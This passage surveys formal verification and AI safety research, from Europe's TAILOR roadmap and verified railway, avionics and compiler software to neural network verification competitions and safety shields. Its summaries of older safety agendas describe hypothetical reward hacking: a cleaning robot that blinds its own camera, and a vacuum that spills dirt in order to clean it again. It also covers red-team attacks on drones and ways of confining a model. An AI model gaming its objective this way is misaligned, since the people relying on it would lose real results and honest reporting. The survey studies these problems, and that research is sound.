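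Some of the research challenges are more precise than others. For safety, the editors want researchers to verify a system "under acceptable assumptions whenever possible", and otherwise to measure how often, how badly and in what circumstances it may fail. They consider traditional safety engineering inadequate for learning systems that interact with people, and want closer links between formal methods and machine learning. For explainability, they ask for models that are accurate and understandable, and for ways to measure how well a person understands an explanation. For fairness, they ask for systems that respect fairness constraints by design.

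A designer who wants to build in fairness must first define it, which is difficult. Heintz told Törneholm (2022), in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI*, that justice could mean giving everyone equal resources or giving each person whatever brings everyone to the same level. A program can check either definition, but choosing between them is not a technical decision.

The second half deals with methods. The chapter on neurosymbolic AI covers how to divide knowledge between the symbolic and neural parts, and whether one representation can serve both. The chapter on agents is the closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. TAILOR warns that an AI agent that can decide for itself how to act carries significant risks of "getting out-of-control". It proposes human specifications and oversight, with model checking and related formal methods as the central tools. Agents should also ask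 for human supervision when a decision looks unethical, not only when they are unable to carry it out.

The same chapter concedes that, apart from DeepMind in London, Europe had done too little work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Training on human feedback depends on that technique, so TAILOR's members, though strong in the methods they recommended for controlling agents, were weaker in the ones companies were already using to shape language models.

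### Language models and alignment

Language models became prominent after TAILOR's members had written their proposal, so the roadmap has an extra chapter on them. It covers biased and toxic output, false statements, poor support for smaller languages, energy use, weak evaluation methods and Europe's dependence on American companies. One training run of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, reportedly cost $12 million, about as much as the European Union gave TAILOR in total. The chapter proposes that European institutions pool their computers and train their own models.

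The chapter discusses who is accountable for a model's output and how to make that output more factual, but it does not treat alignment as a research problem. It leaves out how to make a capable model pursue what its users intend and how to tell whether it does. This was a gap even in 2022, when OpenAI had already published its work on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback.

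TAILOR also judged that these models could not perform "logical reasoning or even very simple deductions", and proposed connecting them to formal knowledge. That judgement has not lasted. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the aid of an AI model. This removes one of the arguments for adding a separate reasoning component, but it doesn't refute TAILOR's main claim, which is about trustworthiness rather than ability.

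TAILOR had promised a second and final version of the roadmap with clearer priorities. In December 2024, over three months after the project ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described the published roadmap as the first version. The new thinking on language models went into a joint agenda of the European networks, which TAILOR led with ELISE, the network for machine learning. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* names safe, reliable and trustworthy foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) as a new priority in the 2024 edition.

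### Projects after TAILOR

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, continued parts of the work through several networks. ELSA, a network for secure and safe AI, is coordinated by the German research centre CISPA, which says that one of the network's three grand challenges concerns robustness guarantees. ELIAS's *Strategic Research Agenda* (2025) lists trustworthy AI for individuals as one of five pillars, alongside topics such as sustainability and start-ups. This second generation of networks also includes ENFIELD and dAIEDGE. The Commission puts its total investment in the AI and robotics networks at over €100 million.

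Priorities changed across the calls for proposals. A 2022 call on CORDIS invited research to complement the earlier networks, including work on hybrid AI and on guarantees about how systems function and perform. By 2024, another call on CORDIS sought large models with significantly higher capabilities or more kinds of input, as well as better trustworthiness. TAILOR's approach survives most clearly in smaller projects. According to CORDIS, researchers in one project on planning and scheduling worked on plans that provably comply with a property the user defines. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI*, published in June 2026 by HaDEA, the agency that manages these grants, introduced six current projects and mentioned neurosymbolic AI in the description of only one, HumAIne.

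IEAI's *Kickstarting Responsible AI* reports that alignAI, a European doctoral network, began work in Munich in May 2025 with 17 doctoral candidates who study how to align language models with human values.

### Two American agendas

Verification was also on the American agenda early. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter with a list of research priorities. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark of MIT turned the list into *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The paper divides the technical work into verification, validity, security and control, and cites the machine-checked seL4 operating system kernel as an example of what verification can do.

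They also explain where it stops. A verification theorem about an AI agent has the form

environment satisfies φ ⇒ behaviour satisfies ψ

and it can mislead in the same two ways as a proof about the level crossing: the assumption φ may be false, or the requirement ψ may be wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner with orders to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial", so no proof can show that ψ is the right requirement.

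*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, illustrates five problems with an imagined office cleaning robot that learns by trial and error. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to learn what to throw away without asking about every object (scalable oversight), experiment with mops but not near electrical sockets (safe exploration), and notice that habits from an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). The paper praises the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but adds that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning and leaves it to another community.

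| Topic | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | TAILOR roadmap (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a system meets a specification | one of four technical headings | related work, often not feasible | central for agents |
| Wrong or incomplete objective | under validity | side effects and reward hacking | no heading; a footnote cites a paper on side effects |
| Conditions unlike those in training | under validity | distributional shift | under safety and robustness |
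| Human supervision | under control | scalable oversight | agents that ask for supervision |
| Harm during learning | no heading | safe exploration | no heading |
| Systems that change themselves | a long-term problem for verification | no heading | automatic tools that adjust a system and warn the user |
| Deliberate attacks | security | a related problem, set aside | under safety and robustness |
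| Fairness and privacy | privacy, under law and ethics | related problems, set aside | a chapter each |
| Energy use | no heading | no heading | under sustainability |

All three agendas deal with changed conditions and human supervision. TAILOR and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's paper also make verification central, which the other American paper does not. The agendas differ most on the problem of giving a system the wrong objective. Both American papers treat this as a central difficulty, whereas in TAILOR's plan for agents, people supply the specification and the research is mostly about how to satisfy it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the American papers, which are six or seven years older and were not meant to plan research for a continent with many laws and languages.

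The documents also deal with different kinds of machine. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write about agents that could become more capable than people and rewrite their own code, and they point out that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle when such an agent tries to prove its successor trustworthy. Amodei and his colleagues discuss a robot that is still learning its job. The TAILOR roadmap opens with a radiologist, a financial broker and a passenger in a self-driving car, each of whom has to decide whether to trust a machine's advice or actions. It covers agents that plan and act in one chapter, and language models that translate and answer questions in another. Developers have since built agents out of language models. These agents have the freedom to act that worried the TAILOR researchers, but lack the explicit model of actions and goals that those working on planning relied on.

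## Systems in service: what verified trains, aircraft and compilers show

Verified software has been in daily use for decades on trains and aircraft, where engineers have an explicit model of what the system can do. Its record shows which faults a proof removes and which remain.

### Paris Métro Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Its developers used the B method, Abrial's successor to Z, for the software that starts and stops the trains and controls the train and platform doors. Abrial (2007) reports in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* that this safety-critical part made up a third of the program and that the developers wrote the rest conventionally.

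A developer using B starts with a short abstract model and adds detail step by step, until a tool can translate the model into ordinary code. Each step creates proof obligations, which are small theorems that the developer must prove before going on. Many of them concern an invariant, a condition that has to hold at all times. If I is the invariant, G the condition under which an operation may happen, and I′ the invariant after the operation, the obligation is

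I ∧ G ⇒ I′

An invariant for a train might be "if the doors are open, the train is standing still". The operation "open the doors" preserves this invariant because it is allowed only when the train is standing still. If the operation "depart" is allowed whenever the signal is green, the proof fails, because a train could leave with its doors open. The developer then has to add the condition that the doors are closed.

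Line 14 produced 27,800 proof obligations. A theorem prover proved 91.9% of them automatically, and people guided the proofs of the rest. The engineers then skipped unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately, and tested only the larger assembly. Abrial reports that all these tests succeeded. Engineers at CLEARSY, which develops the main B tool, wrote in 2007 that the safety software was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it. Abrial and CLEARSY both had an interest in promoting B, but the line was carrying 350,000 passengers a day, and a serious fault would have been hard to hide.

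The proof depends on assumptions about sensors, other machines and staff. It also does not cover the configuration data, which tell the software where the track runs, how fast trains may go and how quickly they brake. A wrong braking curve can make correct software dangerous, just as the slow gate did at the level crossing. Railway companies now use formal tools to check these data. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Siemens gave such a tool deliberately corrupted data. The engineers expected it to find three errors, but it found four, and the extra one was a real error that people checking the data by hand had missed.

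### Astrée and Airbus

Airbus wanted to check large C programs, consisting mostly of code generated from diagrams by another program. Astrée, an analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, checks such programs by abstract interpretation. It tries to prove that a program can never have a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for the space reserved for it. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved this automatically for the Airbus A340's primary flight control software in November 2003. Airbus applied it to the A380's flight control software at the end of 2004, a few months before the A380 first flew.

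Like other sound but incomplete tools, Astrée raises false alarms. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas describe how they cleared these alarms from a program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms, and better settings reduced them to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries.

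In a table with entries 10, 20 and 30, the lower neighbour is between 10 and 20 and the upper one between 20 and 30. If Astrée tracks only these ranges, it cannot rule out 20 − 20 = 0, and so a division by zero. The engineers set it to examine each position in the table separately, so that the difference is either 20 − 10 or 30 − 20, never zero. This change left only 11 alarms, and the engineers eventually removed every false one. At least one alarm was genuine. The programmers had used a constant too large for its type, and the C standard leaves the result to the compiler, though most compilers would have handled it as intended.

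A program without run-time errors can still steer an aircraft the wrong way, and Souyris and Delmas write that their proof does not show the program to be safe. Astrée also works best on programs that do everything in a fixed order. A successor tool still gave many alarms after four years of work on a 1.6-million-line Airbus program whose tasks run concurrently, according to *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR. Flight control is also a small part of an airliner's software. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's primary flight control program at a million lines, while *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) puts all the aircraft's avionics at more than 100 million.

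### CompCert and six years of random tests

Airbus's proofs concern source code, and a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program. The Kiel group in ProCoS had worked on this problem in the 1990s. In the following decade Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and proved it correct in Coq. In Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* the theorem reads, in slightly simplified form:

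Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B, for every B that is not an error

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and ⇓ means "runs with the observable behaviour". The compiler may refuse a program, and a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem. But it never silently changes what a correct program does. Leroy also lists what users must still trust: the formal definitions of the C language and the processor's instructions, the parser, the assembler and linker, the software that turned his Coq code into a working compiler, and Coq itself.

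John Regehr of the University of Utah and his colleagues tested that list. Their program Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In 2011 they reported 325 bugs across all the compilers they tried, including a few in CompCert, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) recount in *The HACMS program*.

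CompCert's wrong translations came from two items on Leroy's list. One was the unproved front end, which reads the C text. A test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the front end produced code that evaluated this true comparison as false. The other was the definition of the processor's instructions, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so no faulty program was produced. The testers found no wrong translations in the proved middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time, though they had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

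This is the best evidence in the section, because the same people gave verified and unverified compilers the same test. However, CompCert produces slower programs than leading compilers do, and simpler compilers make fewer mistakes. When Regehr later ran a million random programs through CompCert and through the popular compiler GCC with its optimisations switched off, CompCert made no errors and GCC made one. The proof therefore matters most to users who want code that is both fast and correct. CompCert has since gone on sale, and *Closing the Gap* (Schommer, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the first commercial optimising compiler with such a proof.

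### seL4 and the American drones

The Australian team behind seL4 proved that every action of this operating system kernel matches its specification. They also proved that it can divide a computer into partitions whose programs cannot interfere with one another. They worked in Isabelle, so the proof depends on a European tool. Stronger properties cost much more to prove:

| Verified software | Size | Property | Effort |
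|---|---|---|---|
| A340 flight control | 132,000 lines of C | no run-time errors | 80 minutes on a PC, after two years of building Astrée |
| Line 14 safety software | 86,000 lines of Ada | code meets its B specification | about 7 person-months for the proofs that people guided |
| CompCert | 42,000 lines of Coq, mostly proof | compiled program behaves like its source | about 3 person-years |
| seL4 | 10,000 lines of C | code meets a full specification | 11 person-years, and 9 more on methods and tools |

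The American agency DARPA used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. The programme began by giving a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle and all its source code. They found serious weaknesses in every one. On a small quadcopter, they cut off the operator mid-flight and took over the controls.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, with proofs that it used memory safely and ignored any command without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in. In the next phase, the researchers put an unverified camera application into one seL4 partition and gave the red team full control of it. The red team destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter,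 withstood the same kind of attack.

Fisher had set the programme up, and Launchbury and Richards worked for DARPA, so they were reporting on their own success. The test excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access, and the proofs do not protect the radio link from jamming. Six weeks without a break-in is a test result, with the usual limits of testing. But the attackers were free to look for mistakes in the proofs' assumptions, which the proofs themselves could not check.

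### VIPER and the word "proved"

VIPER was a simple processor that the British defence ministry developed at Malvern for safety-critical work, and its promoters advertised its design as proven. The designers had described it at four levels of detail, from an overall specification down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn's machine-checked proof linked the top two levels, and she completed only part of the next link. Malvern relied on a systematic form of simulation for the gates. Cohn warned in 1989 that nobody can prove a physical device correct, only a description of it. A year later Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, from the Texas company that had built the verified stack, reviewed the work for NASA and found no complete formal proof. The lawsuit against the ministry was over this gap between the advertising and the proofs.

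James Fetzer, an American philosopher, had already made the general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. For an abstract machine, the premises are true by definition, so the conclusion is certain. People can learn whether a physical computer behaves as the premises state only by observing it, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee how any real system would perform, even in principle.

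Ten leading specialists, including Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 1987 level crossing model, sent an angry reply to the journal that had published Fetzer. They objected that no serious researcher claimed the guarantee he had attacked. John Dobson and Brian Randell of Newcastle University took a middle view, arguing that specialists understood the limits well but that the field's public statements had often left them out. The logician Jon Barwise compared verification with the rest of applied mathematics, where people reason about a model and must remember that it is only a model.

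The VIPER case supports Dobson and Randell, because the researcher who wrote the proofs was more careful than the people who sold the chip. Fetzer was right about certainty, but his argument applies to testing too, since a machine that passed yesterday's tests may fail tomorrow. He also overlooks that proofs help testers locate errors. Once Leroy had proved his theorem, testers knew that any remaining errors in CompCert had to be outside what the theorem covered, and they found them there.

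### Evidence for an outside assessor

Railways and aviation avoid part of VIPER's problem by not letting manufacturers judge their own claims. In European rail, signalling software must meet the standard EN 50128 or its 2023 successor, EN 50716. Engineers grade each function by how much safety depends on it, up to safety integrity level 4, and an assessor independent of the developers examines the evidence. Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods mandatory for the highest level in one passage and strongly recommended in another. The standard's own grade is "highly recommended", so developers who don't use them must justify what they did instead.

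In aviation the equivalent standard is DO-178. Developers break the system requirements down into requirements for each small piece of software, then write the code. They must show that each level complies with the one above and be able to trace every line of code to a requirement. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the approach is process-based, meaning that confidence comes from strictly following the prescribed steps. Moy and Ledinot (2013) write in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work.

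Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs since 2002, and at first had to negotiate this with the authorities as an exception. The 2011 version, DO-178C, permits it through a supplement on formal methods. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run. A proof runs no code, so developers who use one must instead:

- prove every requirement and justify every assumption
- show that the requirements specify an output for all inputs
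- show that no output depends on data it should not depend on
- look for code that serves no requirement, partly by hand

Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. They also report that nobody had died because of wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. Testing produced most of this impressive record, so it is better evidence for strict requirements and outside scrutiny than for proofs. The record also excludes deaths caused by wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and 346 people died after software, working as its requirements specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

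### Certifiers and neural networks

Developers can trace conventional code to requirements, but they cannot do the same for each of the millions of numbers in a neural network. They choose the examples and the training method, and training sets the numbers. Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either, because a single input runs nearly all the code in a simple network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and then check the trained network separately from the finished software. EASA's first guidance, in 2021, covered systems that assist a person, and the 2024 edition added systems that work with a person as a team. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposal for turning this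 guidance into formal specifications.

EASA also studied formal methods with the American manufacturer Collins Aerospace and published the results in 2023. Their example was a network that estimates from sensor readings how much longer a bearing will last. One property they examined was stability, meaning that a small change in the readings should cause only a small change in the estimate. Another was that more signs of wear should never lead to a longer estimate. Some tools for checking such properties apply abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, to the network's arithmetic. Both properties are worth having, but they don't guarantee accuracy, and a network with both could still give a wrong estimate every time.

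French industry has put more money into the same problem than most. Confiance.ai, a national programme with a budget of about €45 million, ran from 2021 to 2024 and brought together Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and others to develop methods for building trustworthy AI into critical products. ANITI, an AI institute founded in Toulouse in 2019, does the more basic research. Some of its members build networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input, so the networks are stable by design and need no separate proof of stability.

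The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends product-safety law to AI in general. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

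The Act is weaker than rail or aviation practice in one important way, because it lets most providers of the listed high-risk systems assess their own systems. Aircraft and trains are largely exempt from its direct duties because their own regulators are to write the corresponding rules. Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, try to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce serious risks. These duties match the methods of alignment researchers and do not involve proof.

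### From narrow systems to general-purpose models

The verified systems have a good record partly because engineers chose what to verify. Line 14's developers proved a third of their program correct, and the seL4 team kept their kernel small enough to verify. The requirements could also be written down. Compiler correctness can be stated in one line, and even seL4's much longer specification covers only how the kernel handles memory, messages and permissions. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose model.

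Fisher and colleagues concluded from their projects that developers should write a program and its proof together, because proving things about finished code is much harder. This makes the outlook worse for verifying trained models, which are finished code produced without a proof in mind.

They also advise against verifying everything, and here the record is more encouraging. The seL4 partition confined the camera application even when expert attackers controlled it, although nobody had proved anything about the application itself. Engineers could put a general-purpose model into such a partition. If the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and the engineers have set the permissions correctly, the model cannot read or change anything outside the partition, however capable it is. But a useful model needs permission to do something, such as send an email, and the kernel cannot judge what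 the email says.

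## Proofs and competitions: verifying neural networks and learned controllers

A verified kernel can confine a neural network even if no one knows what the network will do. Proving properties of the network's output is harder. Researchers have built tools for this since about 2017, and most of them started from a property that can be stated in one line.

### Robustness around one input

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a network misclassify it. Verification researchers try to prove that no such change exists near a given image. Suppose a network assigns the image x₀ to class c, and let f_j(x) be its score for class j on any image x. The network is *locally robust* at x₀ with radius ε if

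f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j, whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each xᵢ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 1/255, each brightness can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 256-level scale. Even a 32-by-32 image has 3,072 of these values, so up to 3³⁰⁷² images fall within this range, a number with 1,466 digits and too many to test individually.

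Researchers can generate this specification for any image classifier without considering what the classifier is for, which probably explains its popularity. It is also weak, because class c may be the wrong answer and the property covers only one small neighbourhood. Turning a camera slightly changes many pixels by much more than one step. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that covers camera movement, but only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

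### Bounds for two neurons

A typical artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂

The task is to prove that y > 0.5. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x + 1 lies between 1 and 2, so does h₁, while h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2, so the method can only show that y lies in [0, 2], and the proof fails. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 0, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes" but adds that these methods work well in practice.

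A better method tracks how each neuron depends on x. It represents x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then h₁ = 1.5 + 0.5e and h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e. The e terms cancel, so y is exactly 1.

That was easy because neither neuron switched off. Now let x go down to −0.4, so that h₂ is zero for some inputs and positive for others. The straight line from 0 at x = −0.4 to 1 at x = 1 never falls below ReLU(x), which gives

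y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 0.4)/1.4

The right side is smallest at x = −0.4, where it equals 0.6, so y > 0.5 still holds. In a large network, thousands of neurons need such lines, and each line adds some error, so the final bound can be useless. A tool can then split the problem into cases. In this example, if x is negative, h₂ is 0 and y = x + 1, which is at least 0.6. Otherwise y is 1. Splitting removes the error, but n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

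### From days to seconds

Two of the first influential tools appeared in 2017. DLV, from Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford, searched systematically through small changes to an image, one layer of the network at a time. Reluplex, by Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and split a neuron into two cases only when necessary.

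At ETH Zurich, Martin Vechev's group applied abstract interpretation, the method Airbus used on its flight software, to neural networks. Their tool AI2 (2018) tracked shared unknowns like the e above, and DeepPoly (2019) bounded each neuron with straight lines. A mainly American group had published CROWN, a method very similar to DeepPoly, in 2018. Also in 2018, Rudy Bunel and colleagues at Oxford showed that several existing methods, including Reluplex, were versions of *branch and bound*, in which a program calculates a bound, splits the problem where the bound is too loose, and tries again. The leading tools now combine fast straight-line bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

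The Reluplex team tested their tool on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The networks have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could write specifications that cover whole regions of the sky instead of only the inputs close to one example. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems, and three tools solved all of them, often in about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of that progress.

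### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven teams submitted tools for the 2026 event, held in Lisbon in July. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input that demonstrated it.

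| Place | Tool | Home institution | Proved | Refuted | Share solved | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois, US, with partners | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook, US | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA, France | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason, US | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt, US | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 0 |
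| 6 | CORA | Technical University of Munich, Germany | 878 | 898 | 53% | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | University of Kent, UK | 1,026 | 1,022 | 61% | 0 |

The ranking uses a score that weights each set of problems equally, so Bright finished behind CORA despite solving more problems. Huan Zhang, who leads the Illinois team, had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to a report from his university, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). The winning tool also has contributors in Aachen, and the competition report's two lead authors work in Munich and Aachen. The field is not much divided by geography, since American and European researchers use the same file formats and test problems.

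Vibecheck, a recent tool, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, finished eleventh. Bak has helped run the competition for years and knew what a good tool needs, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

The 94% is weak evidence about networks in ordinary use, because researchers chose the problems. One of the 24 problem sets, made up of small sentence classifiers, supplied 1,080 problems, almost a third of the total, and the winning team had proposed or co-proposed seven of the sets. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool from Aachen, solved 46% with standard techniques.

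The number of parameters (the values set during training) is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it, though some allowed only one pixel to change. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and straight lines give poor bounds on such products.

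ACT, a tool from Sydney that finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 problems. The organisers counted them because nobody had a counterexample. But the people who set the problems had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to notice. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, which is a reason to doubt this result.

False proofs are the more serious kind of error, and the competition can expose one only if somebody finds a counterexample. When most tools report that a property holds, they cannot yet supply a proof that a small independent program could check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. Milner's group in Edinburgh built its proof assistant around a small trusted core in the 1970s.

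Training a network to have tight bounds can make it easier to verify, but reduces its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of Aachen trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it both correct and robust on 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, the figures for another network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly. Across six of Kaulen's networks, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

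### Shields

Local robustness concerns a single answer, but a controller makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In 2015, Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues in Graz introduced the shield to correct a controller while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues in Nijmegen, Graz and Aachen, extended shields to situations that involve chance.

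One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that should have at most a 0.5% chance of hitting another car. To build the shield, engineers first record how other cars behave in small road networks and turn the frequencies into probabilities. They combine these with the map to get a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A model checker then calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of a collision if the taxi takes that action and then drives as safely as possible. Leaving out passengers and fares, which do not affect collisions, made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller in the experiments.

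Suppose the shield's risk limit is 0.005. It blocks an action with a modelled risk of 0.02 and allows one with a modelled risk of 0.001. If the model understates every risk tenfold, the allowed action has a true risk of 0.01, twice the limit. As with the slow gate at the level crossing, the calculation does not reveal the error. A central dispute about guaranteed safe AI is whether anyone can build a model good enough for this purpose.

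A fixed limit also fails when every available action exceeds it, since the taxi has to do something. Jansen and colleagues therefore compare each action a with the safest one available. The shield allows a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. With δ = 0.2 and a safest action of risk 0.001, the limit is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, as before. In a dangerous spot where even the safest action has a risk of 0.1, the same rule allows actions with a risk of up to 0.5. Engineers can set δ to 1 in such states, which leaves only the safest action.

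The small risks that a shield allows also add up. If each of 100 decisions carries an avoidable collision risk of 0.004, the chance of at least one collision is about one in three, even though the shield approved every decision. Researchers are still working on shields with firmer probabilistic guarantees, for example Heck, Macák and colleagues in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

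Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man and on simulated service robots in a warehouse. In both, agents trained with a shield learned better strategies, committed fewer safety violations and needed far fewer practice runs than unshielded ones. So a shield can help learning as well as restrict it, probably because an agent that survives longer sees more of the game. However, Pac-Man's ghosts are much easier to model than drivers, so these results may not carry over to driving.

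The shield may also lack exact information about the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses noisy sensor readings to estimate how likely each action is to be safe, and shifts the agent's choices accordingly. Suppose an agent would accelerate or brake with probability 0.5 each, and the readings imply that accelerating is safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.1 and 0.45, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.18 and 0.82. The agent still accelerates almost one time in five, so this kind of shield makes unsafe actions rarer but does not rule them out.

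### Neural certificates

A shield needs a table of states and actions, but drones and pendulums move continuously, so their states do not fit into a finite table. For these systems, engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V, which gives every state a number that is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Under standard technical conditions, a system with such a function always settles at the resting point, as a marble with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. The function is a certificate, like the list of reachable states at the level crossing.

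*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that alternates between two programs. A *learner* trains a neural network V to meet the Lyapunov conditions at a set of sample states. A *verifier* then tries to prove that V meets them everywhere, using a solver, a program that decides logical and arithmetical formulas. If the proof fails, the solver returns a state where V breaks a condition, and the learner adds that state to the samples.

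Take a system whose state x becomes −x/2 at each step. It jumps from side to side and settles at 0. Suppose the learner has seen only negative samples and proposes

V(x) = ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x)

At x = −1 this looks fine, because V falls from 4 to 0.5. The verifier finds the counterexample x = 1, where the next state is −0.5 and V rises from 1 to 2. After adding this point to its samples, the learner might change the 4 to a 1. V is then the distance from 0, which halves at every step, so the verifier accepts it. Nobody has to trust the learner, because the verifier checks every proposal and a bad one only causes delay.

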